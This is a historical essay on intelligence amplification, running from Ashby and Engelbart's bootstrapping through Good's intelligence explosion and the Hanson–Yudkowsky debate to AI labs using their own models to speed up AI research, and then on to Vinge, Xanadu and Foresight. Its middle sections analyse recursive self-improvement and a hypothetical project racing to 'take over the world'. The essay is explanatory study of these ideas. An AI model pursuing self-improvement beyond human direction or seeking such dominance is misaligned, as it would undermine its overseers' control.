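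The possibilities could even come from chance. TIME quotes Ashby's observation that a long enough random sequence "will contain all the answers". It will also contain far more wrong answers, so success depends on how quickly the machine can discard them. In his book, Ashby imagined searching for one particular atom among the roughly 10<sup>73</sup> in the visible universe. Testing a million atoms a second would take so many centuries that the number would not fit across his page. If the searcher could instead ask once a second which half of the remaining atoms contained the right one, about 243 questions would find it in just over four minutes.

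This works only when the searcher can reject many possibilities together. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 tries, but if nothing clicks until all four are right, he may need all 10,000. Ashby thought most systems on earth divide into parts that people can deal with separately, like the dials of the clicking lock. His amplifier would be much less useful on problems that don't divide this way.

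Someone also has to supply the criterion for selection. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence* entry divides intelligence into drawing useful distinctions and choosing among the things distinguished, and credits Ashby mainly with work on choosing. Licklider had wanted help earlier, while a person was still deciding what question to ask, and a machine that selects by a fixed criterion offers little at that stage.

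### How Engelbart came to accept the term

During Engelbart's study, people joked that he was after an "intelligence amplifier". He at first rejected the term because he believed the only hope was to better match people's existing intelligence to their problems, not to make them more intelligent.

Engelbart changed his mind after considering where a computer gets its apparent intelligence. When a computer does something sophisticated, a programmer can break the performance down into statements in a programming language, and those into basic machine commands. A machine designer can trace the commands to registers and adders, and other engineers can trace those to circuits and transistors. None of them will find a part that contains the intelligence, though a layman may imagine a mysterious power inside. Engelbart concluded that the intelligence came from organisation, or "synergism", meaning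 that the parts do more together than the sum of what they do separately. He thought the same was true of the nerve cells in a brain. On this view, a person, tools, language and methods could form a more intelligent whole even if the person's brain had not improved.

Engelbart accepted the term "intelligence amplification", adding that it "does not imply any attempt to increase native human intelligence". In his account, the amplified intelligence belongs to the H-LAM/T system, which is the person together with tools, language, methods and training, and those four means are the amplifier. In the 1963 chapter he accepted the term only "in a special sense". Some of the chapter's wording may be Rowena Swanson's, because she extracted and organised its text. She supervised the project for the Air Force.

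Engelbart borrowed Ashby's term, intelligence amplification, for a different arrangement. In Ashby's, a person sets the criterion and builds the machine that does the selecting. Ashby even asked whether people might build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society. In Engelbart's, the person stays inside the system and works with it minute by minute. By 1962, the term already covered both a machine that surpasses its designer and a person who works better with help.

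Engelbart gave the person in his system many jobs, from goal setter and policy maker to clerk and janitor, and called him the system's proprietor, "or at least a major stockholder". The person did not have to direct every step. In the fictional demonstration, Joe wants a name and a definition for a new category. The computer asks him a series of questions, some of which he answers by pointing a light pen at a scale between two adjectives. After a little over a minute, it offers two names and a definition. Joe remarks that, for the moment, the computer is "in the executive seat". He started the process and can take the definition apart afterwards, but he does not need to remember the rules of the analysis that produced it.

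### How far the person could change

Native intelligence, in the sense of what someone can do mentally without outside aids, rises with training. If the power fails after the architect has used his system for five years, he loses the screen, the clerk and the stored lists, but keeps the concepts and planning habits he learned while using them. He may well design better with a pencil than he did before he had the system. Engelbart's disclaimer holds only if "native" means something narrower, such as inborn capacity.

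Much of what the system did was meant to change what was in the person's head. Engelbart used "mental structure" for the organisation of images, associations and concepts, conscious or not, that gives someone understanding and judgement. He assumed that the decisive step towards solving a hard problem would come from the person's mental structure at that moment, and that all the earlier work, such as sorting notes and redrawing diagrams, served to get it into the right state. He didn't know how mental structure develops, and wondered whether the process was more like growing a garden, coaching a basketball team or assembling a machine. But he knew from schools that other people could help it develop, and he thought researchers could find out by trial which experiences worked.

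Engelbart also expected that better ways of handling symbols outside the head would give a person better concepts, which would in turn let the person learn more powerful ways of handling symbols. Some of the gain would therefore be in the person, even though he attributed the amplified intelligence to the whole system.

The disclaimer is harder to reconcile with Engelbart's discussion of memory, pattern perception and "intelligence" itself. A person relies on these at every level of the hierarchy, so their effects compound. He reasoned that the most effective systems would require people to develop these abilities "as fully as possible", through training, "special mental tricks", improved language and new methods. All of this is learning, and the wording suggests bringing out a capacity people already have. Even so, he was proposing to work on intelligence directly, as well as on the match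 between intelligence and problems.

Engelbart called a capability basic if researchers could not usefully change it by any means they were willing to consider. How far a finger can extend is basic because the joints and tendons set the limit, but its strength and speed are not, since exercise can improve them. Researchers therefore had to decide which means they would allow before they could list the basic capabilities. Some projects might rule out long retraining or undignified behaviour, while others might allow years of special training, very expensive equipment or "the use of special drugs".

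He offered this only as an example. The research he recommended did not involve drugs and began with a few programmers improving their own working tools. But he did not object to drugs, and the remark also appears in the 1963 chapter. By his definition, if a drug improved memory, memory would no longer be basic and would become another thing to redesign. What counts as fixed in a person therefore depends on which techniques exist and which ones a project will accept.

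Engelbart accepted from clinical psychology that irrational unconscious processes prompt much of what people do, and that people then make up satisfying reasons for it. He thought the first researchers might have to work around this problem, and that solving it might have to wait until people had become more effective thinkers.

Engelbart had practical reasons for not trying to increase inborn capacity. He thought it unlikely that intelligence was what limited people's effectiveness in 1962. Dozens of disciplines could still contribute better tools and methods, and he saw no reason why the gains could not be as large as those in travel since the days of horses and sailing boats. His argument is about where to start, so it does not rule out changing the brain. If tools and methods improved until inborn capacity became the main limit, the same reasoning would favour working on that next.

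## Bootstrapping, or using better tools to build better tools

Engelbart wanted his own research staff to be the first to benefit from their research. Building tools for complex problems is itself a complex problem, so a group that had built one good set of tools could use it to design the next. He called this strategy bootstrapping, after the saying about pulling yourself up by your own bootstraps.

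In 1962 Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers, partly because better programmers would build better versions of the system. A program also has an exact form that a computer can process, so a computer could help a programmer sooner than it could help a lawyer or a diplomat. Finally, he thought it would be easier to tell whether a programmer had become more effective.

### Doing the work, improving it, and improving the improvement

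In later years Engelbart sorted the work of any organisation into three activities, labelled A, B and C. A is the organisation's ordinary business, B is the effort to do A better, and C is the effort to do B better. In an accounts office, A would be closing the books every month. A manager who brings in software that cuts the job from ten days to five is doing B. C would be improving how the office finds and tries such software and trains people to use it, so that the next change takes three months instead of a year. Bootstrapping means using the results of B and C to carry out further B and C work.

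Engelbart thought organisations neglected C, and a simple example shows why this concerned him. Suppose B raises an office's output by 10 per cent every year. After ten years, output is about 2.6 times its starting level. If C raises the yearly gain by one percentage point each year, from 10 per cent in the first year to 19 per cent in the tenth, output reaches about 3.9 times its starting level. This assumes that good improvements never get harder to find, though in most offices they surely would.

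### The Augmentation Research Center

Engelbart's laboratory at SRI, which became known as the Augmentation Research Center, practised bootstrapping from the mid-1960s. The staff used NLS to write its own code and to store their designs, manuals and reports. The system stored text as a numbered outline. A user could shrink a long document to the first line of each entry, follow a link to another file, or move a heading with everything under it. A programmer who found a command clumsy could change it and then work with the new version. The group also wrote Tree Meta, a program for making compilers, which translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, and used it to create the special languages in which they wrote NLS.

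Good display screens were too expensive to give to everyone, so the group improvised by keeping small ones in the computer room, pointing a television camera at each and sending the picture to a monitor at someone's workstation.

In the mid-1960s the group also timed people picking out targets on a screen with several devices, including a light pen, a joystick, a knee control and the wooden mouse that the engineer Bill English had built. Practised users did best with the mouse, though beginners were quicker with the light pen and the knee control. Engelbart chose the mouse because he was designing for people who would put in the practice, as his own staff did.

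On 9 December 1968 Engelbart showed NLS to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. He sat on stage for ninety minutes with a keyboard, a mouse and a set of five keys that he pressed in chords with his left hand. Microwave links connected him to the computer in Menlo Park, about 30 miles away. He edited a shopping list and sorted it under headings, then shared a screen with a colleague there whose face appeared beside the text. The show also covered bootstrapping, when the programmer Jeff Rulifson used NLS to explain how the group had written NLS.

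The demonstration proved that the tools worked and that a small laboratory was far ahead of everyone else. It is weaker evidence for bootstrapping. We would need to know how long the same people would have taken with ordinary tools to tell how much bootstrapping contributed, and nobody seems to have tried to find out. The group also had unusual talent and steady money from ARPA and NASA.

The laboratory's position got worse in the 1970s. English left in 1971 for PARC, the research centre that Xerox had just opened in Palo Alto, and several colleagues followed. Robert Taylor, Engelbart's old sponsor, was already there. PARC was going to build small computers for individual users, while Engelbart stuck with a large shared system for users willing to train. His laboratory also ran the information service for ARPA's new computer network. This work took up staff time and brought in users who had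 not agreed to years of practice. ARPA's funding for the laboratory ended in 1977, the year SRI sold the system.

Losing staff hurts a bootstrapping group more than most groups. Engelbart had counted on gains that built on one another, and many of those gains were his staff's skills. When English went to Xerox, he took his skills with him. People elsewhere kept improving the ideas, but Engelbart could no longer feed the results back into his own work.

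### Good's machine that designs machines

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing during the war, described a different loop. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) spells out the repetition that Good left implicit, in which the first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. The paper counts this as recursive self-improvement whether a system edits its own files or builds a new one.

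Engelbart's loop and Good's are easy to confuse because both feed improvements back into the process that produced them, but they differ in who designs the improvements. NLS improved only when people at the Augmentation Research Center worked on it, whereas Good's machine could design its successor without human help.

Engelbart's loop was limited by how fast people learn. His staff could get better tools and methods, but they still had to learn them, and a new recruit had to start from the beginning. Good's loop could go faster because each new machine is a better designer than the one before, with nothing to relearn. Engelbart expected large gains from bootstrapping, with people doing the designing throughout, but he never predicted an intelligence explosion.

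### Hanson's case for Engelbart as a precedent

Four decades later, Engelbart's laboratory became a test case in an argument about Good's intelligence explosion. In November 2008 Hanson described an imaginary company called UberTool on Overcoming Bias, the blog where he and Yudkowsky were debating. The company planned to make rapid progress with a set of tools that improved one another, until it could "take over the world". Hanson asked his readers what would persuade them that such a plan was reasonable.

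The next day Hanson said that, of the people he knew of, Engelbart had come closest to trying it. Soon after the computer, the most powerful invention of the century, appeared, Engelbart saw that computer tools could improve one another in a tighter loop than other tools, and he foresaw in some detail what they would look like. He then led a skilled team for years and produced working systems. Hanson noted, to Engelbart's credit, that he never suggested his team might take over the world. But if this was "a perfect storm for a tool takeoff scenario", Hanson asked, what odds should a sensible observer have given it?

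This did not happen, so anyone who expects a small AI project to race ahead of the world has to explain why a bootstrapping loop that looked so promising in 1968 did not have that effect.

One commenter on Overcoming Bias said that computers had taken over the world very quickly, and that most of the innovation had come from people other than Engelbart. Another explanation in the same thread was that each generation of computing makes the next easier to build but is not enough to build it. The mouse speeds up every later task, for example, but it could not write Windows XP by itself. People still have to supply factories, money and thousands of hours of skilled work.

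### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2008) answered on 26 November in *Engelbart*, admitting that his first reaction had been "What on Earth? With a mouse?" After reading the opening parts of the 1962 report, he could see what Hanson meant, but he thought Engelbart had made two mistakes.

Yudkowsky thought one of Engelbart's mistakes was to underestimate how much thinking is unconscious. People notice when they say the word "apple", but when they picture an apple upside down, they have no idea how the visual cortex does it. Engelbart's tools helped people work with words and other symbols they know they are using, but didn't help with unconscious thinking. Yudkowsky conceded that he was "reading heavily between the lines of one single paper".

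The other mistake was to imagine how someone like Engelbart would use the tools, rather than how an average user would. Yudkowsky pointed to the shutdown menu in Windows Vista. 43 people at Microsoft had some influence on it, and they argued for more than a year and produced something very ordinary. He thought no software could turn an average user into an Engelbart, and that only direct changes to the brain were likely to do so.

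He gave a numerical example of the hidden work. Suppose Engelbart expects cutting and pasting to make a writer 20 per cent more productive, but overestimates by a factor of ten how much of the work of writing is dealing with the typewriter. The rest is finding good sentences and arguments, which the machine does not help with. The real gain is then 2 per cent.

Yudkowsky supposed the factor of ten and gave no measurement for it. Licklider's 1957 diary is evidence against it, since most of his "thinking" time went on preparation, much of which a machine could have done. But the diary covers only one man, and writing may not divide neatly into preparation and thought, since a writer can find the argument while retyping a page. Yudkowsky had met an older science-fiction author who went back to the typewriter because the word processor tempted him to polish too much.

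### The arithmetic of feedback

Yudkowsky took his measure of feedback, k, from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. For tools, it is the size of the next gain as a fraction of the last one. If a first improvement brings a gain of g, the improved tools bring a further gain of gk, those bring gk², and so on. When k is below 1 the gains shrink, and the total is

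g + gk + gk² + gk³ + … = g/(1 − k).

Suppose new tools make a group 10 per cent more productive, and each later round of improvement adds k times the gain of the round before. If k is 0.2, the second round adds 2 per cent, the third adds 0.4, and the total settles at 12.5 per cent. With k at 0.5 the total would be 20 per cent, and with k at 0.9 it would be 100. At k = 1 every round adds as much as the one before, and above 1 every round adds more. In both cases the total keeps growing until something outside the formula, such as a shortage of money or ideas, stops it.

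The formula leaves out how long a round takes. If each round took ten years, a group with k above 1 would seem to be improving only slightly for most of a human career. The formula also treats k as fixed, but in one of Yudkowsky's examples a 50 per cent gain leads to a 10 per cent gain and then a 1 per cent gain, so k falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Multiplied together, these gains make the team about 1.67 times as productive, which is a large improvement for a company but not enough to outcompete an outside world with a thousand times as many people.

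Yudkowsky compared a loop with very little feedback to an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. If someone runs the compiler on its own code, it might become 50 per cent faster. Running it a second time makes it no faster, because the sped-up compiler makes the same improvements as the original, only in less time.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson had asked Yudkowsky whether he really believed that modern computers made an office worker only 10 per cent more productive than the non-computer tools of the 1950s did, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky used the compiler to answer him. He said that even a 50 per cent gain would not matter for this argument unless it led to tools that produced further gains.

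The answer is stronger on the first half of the question than on the second. In 1960 a programmer might lose most of a day to one badly punched card. At the Augmentation Research Center he could correct the mistake at a screen and carry on, and since he was often working on the next version of the system, the hours he saved went back into toolmaking. The day after his reply, Yudkowsky granted that some ways of using computers to improve computers are nearly repeatable. He still did not think the effect was strong enough to keep k above 1, even for an Engelbart who made his own chips and generated his own electricity.

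His better argument, I think the evidence suggests, is about size.

If a company creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by 0.5 per cent, because its private tools have no effect on the other 99 per cent. The same tools can therefore have a high k for a whole industry and a very low one for any single team. A commenter on Overcoming Bias illustrated the industry's loop by pointing out that nobody could lay out the billions of transistors in the next processor without computers that run on the current one. Yudkowsky accepted that Engelbart had succeeded in this wider sense, since computer mice spread around the world as part of "a broad slow cascade" that merged into ordinary economic growth.

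His claim about hidden work seems less secure given his doubt that computers had yet improved people's thinking as much as the Scientific Revolution did. The Scientific Revolution changed methods, concepts and training, but not the brain. If it improved thinking, then some of the hidden work can be changed by what people learn, as Engelbart had assumed when he gave language, methods and training equal weight with machines. Few people have tried those means as Engelbart intended, and hardly anyone outside his circle learned even the five-key chords.

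Hanson also raised an objection about autonomy. One commenter argued that AI would be different because a self-improving AI needs only itself to build its successor, so its makers could leave it alone overnight. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied by asking why such an AI would be so much more autonomous than a team improving its own tools. An AI also needs chips, electricity and experiments. Later that month Hanson wrote that anyone who thinks AI favours a single winner far more than any earlier technology did needs "a damn good additional argument", and that he had not yet heard one.

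Yudkowsky's argument rested on an exception he had made in his reply. He said it "would be a different story" if the tool were itself a mind and could take over more and more of the intellectual work that outsiders do.

### Laboratories that use their own models

AI companies now use their models to build the next ones, which is bootstrapping in Engelbart's sense, with a tool that can do some of the thinking. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report from September 2026, gives the fullest public figures. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from about 1 per cent early in the year. AI collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the work, and about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Claude was not fully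 autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The estimate of pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check all of the reasoning. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, the speed-up comes mainly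 from AI that helps researchers, with little so far from AI working alone.

If the doubling is real, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. A model's ability depends on both computing power and methods, so to double overall progress, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows only with the square root of labour, so the company needs four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

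Yudkowsky discounted Engelbart's gains in much the same way, since most of a speed-up in desk work is lost before it reaches overall progress. Here a tenfold gain shrinks to a doubling, while in his example a writer's 20 per cent gain shrank to 2 per cent. Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree with him, stresses that if half of a job is not coding and nothing can substitute for that half, even instant, free coding can at most double the output.

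None of these figures is k. A doubling could come from a first gain of 80 per cent with k at 0.2, or from a first gain of 20 per cent with k at 0.8, because the successive gains add up to 100 per cent in both cases. The first loop is nearly finished after two or three rounds, while the second is close to runaway growth. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point with a more detailed model, in which self-amplifying progress starts at a stability boundary and not at a particular level of intelligence. It notes that evaluations do not yet identify how much a better AI researcher raises the productivity of later AI development. Delays between research and deployment and increasingly hard research problems affect what happens near the boundary.

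In Yudkowsky's account of Engelbart, hidden thought set a limit that no version of NLS could raise. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that as AI systems replace people in more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the process, which is a reason to expect k to rise. Harder problems tend to lower it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within that year.

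People still make most of the decisions about which goals to pursue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but lags well behind them at judging which goals are worth pursuing. Judging goals is close to the work Yudkowsky had in mind when he wrote that the hard creative labour happens in the shower. Claude's research judgement has improved, though. In an internal experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by the following April.

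## How the older ideas reached the 1990s circle

Vinge wrote about amplifying intelligence three decades after Licklider and Engelbart, partly in the same words. He may have read them, but the words may also have been in general use, or he may have looked at the same machines and drawn the same conclusion. Some people in the 1990s circle knew Engelbart's work and cited it, but no known document shows that Vinge did.

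### Vinge's thirty sources

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists thirty sources, of which nine are fiction and none is by Licklider, Engelbart or Ashby. Yet Vinge called for "human/computer symbiosis" in art and discussed groupware, software that helps several people work on one task. He cited two science-fiction stories, Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" and his own "Bookworm, Run!", for the old idea of connecting a brain to a computer.

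The omission matters more because Vinge was careful about credit. He listed private communications, and in one entry he asked for help tracing a rule of I. J. Good's that he remembered hearing about in the 1960s. The New York Times' *A Scientist's Art* (2001), a profile of Vinge, describes him as scrupulous about crediting others. If he had knowingly taken an idea from Licklider, he would probably have said so. He also wrote that most of the people developing intelligence amplification did not recognise it as such, and he urged readers to see something as profound in interface research as in AI. Engelbart had been making that case since 1962, so anyone who had read his report would have known he was an obvious exception.

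Vinge gave no source for groupware, decision-support software or Usenet, the discussion network he credited with a "group mind". He seems to have treated them as common knowledge, so Engelbart's absence from those passages is weak evidence that he didn't know Engelbart's work. By 1993 Vinge had taught networks and operating systems for years, and he almost certainly knew Engelbart's name, if only as the inventor of the mouse. But knowing the name doesn't mean he had read Engelbart's report on language, methods and training.

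When Vinge (2005) gave a talk on the singularity twelve years later, the same three names were still missing from his references. He described Anderson's "Kings Who Die" as the earliest story he knew about amplifying intelligence by linking a brain to a computer. It appeared in March 1962, seven months before Engelbart finished his report. Vinge had evidently thought about forerunners, and those he named for this idea came from science-fiction magazines. His remark is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because he was dating stories about brain links, and neither Ashby nor Engelbart had written one.

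Vinge told The New York Times that his ideas about the singularity and the future of computing had "basically occurred" to him from his experience of computers. He also said that science fiction, which he had read and written since childhood, had shaped his outlook. He published "Bookworm, Run!", whose hero is a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence, in 1966, but did not start "playing with real computers" until the early 1970s. He was writing about amplified intelligence well before he had used the machines that Licklider and Engelbart wrote about. These dates support his account, which is useful because people's memories of where they got an idea are not very reliable.

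The shared vocabulary is weak evidence on whether Vinge drew on the earlier writers. His idea of a superhumanly intelligent user comes close to Licklider's hope for a partnership that "will think as no human brain has ever thought". But Vinge could also have taken the word "symbiosis" from a book in his bibliography by Lynn Margulis, a biologist known for arguing that complex cells began as partnerships between simpler ones. He cited her in the essay as a precedent for Intelligence Amplification (IA). He introduced that name with the words "I call this", although Ashby's similar term was 37 years old by then. He may have picked up the phrase and forgotten where, or he may have invented it, since reversing the initials of AI makes it a natural label.

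Engelbart's work could also have reached Vinge through the computers he used, even if he never read about it. The Los Angeles Times' *Decades Later, a PC Visionary's Views Continue to Bewilder Some* notes that companies brought nearly everything in the 1968 demonstration to market 10 to 25 years later. In 1993 a computer scientist like Vinge used some of Engelbart's inventions every day. Using them would have given him good reason to think that interfaces mattered, but it would not have taught him about Engelbart's larger program.

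### Whole Earth

*Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version of Vinge's essay in its Winter 1993 issue. The magazine descended from the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a counterculture guide to tools and ideas. Stewart Brand, who edited the catalog and founded the magazine, knew Engelbart's laboratory at first hand, having worked a camera in Menlo Park during the 1968 demonstration. Vinge had already presented the paper in March, so its publication in the magazine is evidence that his ideas reached Engelbart's old acquaintances, but not evidence of what he had taken from them.

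Brand also helped to found Global Business Network, a consultancy that hired Vinge and other science-fiction writers to imagine futures for its clients. If Vinge started there before 1993, Brand could have told him about Engelbart's laboratory. The New York Times profile gives no starting date, and even an early date would not show that Brand did so.

### What Nelson owed to Engelbart

The better-documented route is through Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext" for writing that readers can follow along many linked paths. His lifelong project was Xanadu, a proposed worldwide library of linked documents. Nelson (1999) recalled in a Stanford talk, *The Unfinished Revolution and Xanadu*, that he began designing it in 1960, after a computer course at graduate school convinced him that people would spend the rest of history working at screens. The Doug Engelbart Institute agrees that Engelbart's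 group began without knowing of Nelson's work.

Nelson visited Engelbart in the spring of 1967 to discuss working for him. After seeing the mouse, he stopped assuming that people would use light pens. He liked Engelbart enormously, but thought his emphasis on collaboration "completely naive". Nelson had fought over creative control since his student theatre days, and he wanted software that would protect a dissenter from the group. Thirty years later he told the Stanford audience that he was coming round to collaboration, though he still wanted to know how to empower people who disagreed.

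Nelson got a pointing device and a good deal of encouragement from Engelbart, but not hypertext. Much of the resemblance between their work comes from Vannevar Bush. Engelbart knew Bush's memex article, and Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* (2025), a history of Xanadu, quotes a 1965 paper in which Nelson compared his own plan to "the personal side of Bush's Memex". Barnet and Tofts observe that writers routinely trace hypertext through these three men. They decline to add another history in which each step causes the next, and the dates support their caution.

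### Xanadu's programmers

Wolf (1995) reports in *The Curse of Xanadu* that Nelson recruited most of his followers through *Computer Lib*, a huge, chaotic book he self-published in 1974 and modelled on the *Whole Earth Catalog*. Mark Miller read it as a freshman at Yale, and in 1976, aged 19, he lectured to Nelson's students on his own plans for similar software. In the summer of 1979 he joined Nelson's programmers, who hoped to build a universal library, in a rented house in Swarthmore, Pennsylvania. They spent most of their time there talking about data structures. Drexler, then a graduate student interested in solar sails and microscopic machines, became a frequent guest and friendly critic.

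Miller left for other work and came back in 1988, for reasons he explained in an article in *Extropy*. *The Open Society and Its Media* (Miller, Tribble and colleagues, 1994) reports that he was both excited and frightened by nanotechnology, and thought no individual was clever enough to work out how to survive it. Better media for public argument seemed to him at the time to be the only hope.

The article opens with Engelbart's brick and pencil and cites the 1962 report by its full title. This is the clearest documented link between Engelbart's program and the Extropians. Engelbart had drawn a lesson about language and thought from the brick, but Miller and his colleagues took from it a method of making something worse, asking what made the difference and then moving the other way. They applied the method to whole societies, with Marx as the man who had tied "a very large brick to a very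 large pencil". In their view, that experiment had shown that a society needs open markets and open media.

### How links would expose errors

The theory behind Xanadu drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge evolves as people put forward conjectures, others spread them, and criticism weeds out the bad ones. Drexler had already applied this idea to computers. *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book on nanotechnology, has a chapter on hypertext, and he developed the argument in a 1991 paper that the Xanadu team acknowledged. The argument was that if better criticism makes knowledge improve faster, a publishing system should make criticism easy to find.

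Readers of a printed article have trouble finding later criticism of it. Suppose an article relies on a fourth law of thermodynamics, and a physicist publishes a reply pointing out that no such law exists. The reply cites the article, but the article came first and cannot cite the reply, so someone who reads only the article has no way of knowing about the criticism. Links on the World Wide Web have the same defect, because they run only from the newer page to the older one.

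Miller and colleagues wanted links that a critic could attach to a single phrase without the author's permission, and that readers of the original would see. A reader who reached the fourth law would find the objection there, and could then look for the best answer to it. If nobody had answered the objection after years in public view, the lack of an answer would be informative too.

They argued that one-way links can make even honest scholars more partisan. For example, a student in one of two rival schools of economists might read her school's papers and follow their citations to the other school's work. Those citations lead mostly to the arguments her teachers find easiest to refute, so she becomes more confident as she checks more of them. With two-way links, she could also start from her teachers' papers and find the strongest attacks on them.

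Xanadu stored each passage once, in a common pool, and treated documents as arrangements of those passages, to keep authors from escaping criticism by reissuing a text. If the same paragraph appeared in three documents, an objection made in one showed up in all three. The programmers called this transclusion. To deal with large numbers of worthless comments, they let readers endorse links and let other readers see only the links endorsed by people they trusted. This helps readers who want good criticism, but those who trust only their allies could use the same filter to hide everything they ought to see, and the designers had no real solution to that problem.

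By 1994 the Xanadu team had a working but buggy server, an unfinished program for users and no investors. Breeden's summary of Drexler's paper gives much the same specification, with two-way links, comments on single sentences and filters. Hanson shared these hopes but drew a more modest conclusion from Xanadu's failure. Around 1996 he was pressing for a browser button that would use a search engine to list the pages linking to the one on screen, so that readers could find critics without waiting for anyone to rebuild the Web.

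### Betting on disputed claims

Hanson also proposed using betting markets to judge disputed claims. In 1990 he set up a small market at Xanadu in which employees bet on questions such as whether cold fusion was real, and he soon described the general scheme, "idea futures", in *Extropy*.

Suppose people disagree about whether anyone will build a working nanotechnology factory by 2010. A bank takes in a dollar and issues two coupons, one that pays a dollar if the claim turns out to be true and one that pays a dollar if it turns out to be false. Exactly one of them will pay, so the bank risks nothing. People then trade the coupons, and those who bet wrong lose money to those who bet right. If the "true" coupon trades at 20 cents, the price implies a chance of about 20 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance is 50 per cent expects to make 30 cents on every coupon she buys at that price, and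 her buying pushes the price up. Someone who thinks it is 5 per cent can buy the "false" coupon at 80 cents and expect to make 15.

Miller and his colleagues had left using computers to open up markets "as a mission for the reader", which Hanson had in effect already taken up. Xanadu would have let readers see the objections to a claim, but not how much they mattered. Hanson's market produces a number instead, though a price of 20 cents doesn't explain why the factory is unlikely. The market also needs a judge to settle each claim and traders willing to tie up money until then, which is a lot to ask for a question about 2010. Hanson shared Engelbart's wish to make groups think better, but he took his method from financial markets, and it doesn't depend on the 1962 report.

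### Foresight's web annotations

Drexler's Foresight Institute tried to add links that the existing Web lacked. Tanya Jones of Foresight presented the results at a colloquium that Engelbart held at Stanford in early 2000. In *Foresight web enhancement*, she told the audience, which included Engelbart, that the project aimed to carry out key parts of the hypertext vision of Engelbart, Nelson and Drexler. The institute itself thus named Engelbart as a source.

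Ka-Ping Yee wrote the main program, CritLink. A member of the audience wondered whether he had written it for Foresight, and the Foresight Institute's list of conference talks, *Foresight Archives*, does give the institute as one of his two affiliations. To use CritLink, a reader typed "crit.org" in front of a web address. Foresight's computer fetched the page, looked up comments in its database and displayed the page with small coloured triangles where people had commented. The colour showed whether a comment was a remark, a question, support or an objection. The page's owner did not have to agree to the comments and could not delete them, though moving the page to a new address would detach them.

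In Foresight's largest public test of the software, its supporters marked up an unflattering article on nanotechnology from the April 1996 *Scientific American*. Jones thought the exercise had helped them find out where they agreed, but it also showed the software's limits. When half a dozen people commented on the same paragraph, triangles stretched across the screen and nobody could find anything. Jones concluded that the system worked best on single documents, such as a policy draft that a small team had revised until everyone accepted it. In such cases, people already want to agree. She conceded that the tool would not help with someone whom no amount of information could persuade.

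Jones hoped to build the next version with Engelbart, who was already an adviser to the Foresight Institute. The institute's obituary of him, *Foresight Advisor Doug Engelbart, 1925-2013, will be greatly missed* (2013), says that he had served on its advisory board since 1997 and had joined it in promoting online systems for discussion and argument. The appointment came eleven years after *Engines of Creation* and four years after Vinge's essay, so it cannot have influenced either. It shows that two groups recognised an interest they already shared.

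### Collective IQ

By then Engelbart was describing that interest as "collective IQ". Engelbart (2011) notes in *Toward Boosting Our Collective IQ* that his selected writings appeared as *Boosting Our Collective IQ* for a World Wide Web conference in 1995. Engelbart and Rulifson (1999), in *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence*, explain the term by imagining an observer who watches how an organisation deals with the outside world. The observer would soon get a sense of how well the organisation understands what is going on, how quickly it decides, how good its plans are and whether it learns. A hospital with excellent doctors might still do badly if the night shift never hears what the day shift discovered.

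Engelbart's remedy was a "dynamic knowledge repository", like a handbook that its users keep up to date. Textbooks come out at irregular intervals, and in a fast-moving field they are soon wrong. In keeping with bootstrapping, he wanted the handbook to also cover the organisation's own tools. "IQ" was a figure of speech, because he offered no test for comparing organisations, and without one it is hard to know whether any repository worked.

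He gave this explanation on 9 December 1998, at a symposium for the thirtieth anniversary of Engelbart's demonstration. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Celebrating the 30th anniversary of Doug's 1968 Demo* lists Drexler on a panel about new horizons and Brand and Nelson as lecturers, but does not list Vinge. According to Chalmers, who reported on the day, Drexler complained that the Web had "the half that lets everyone speak" but lacked the backlinks that would let critics be heard. He argued that bad ideas needed comments so that they would sink. His hypertext chapter makes the same argument.

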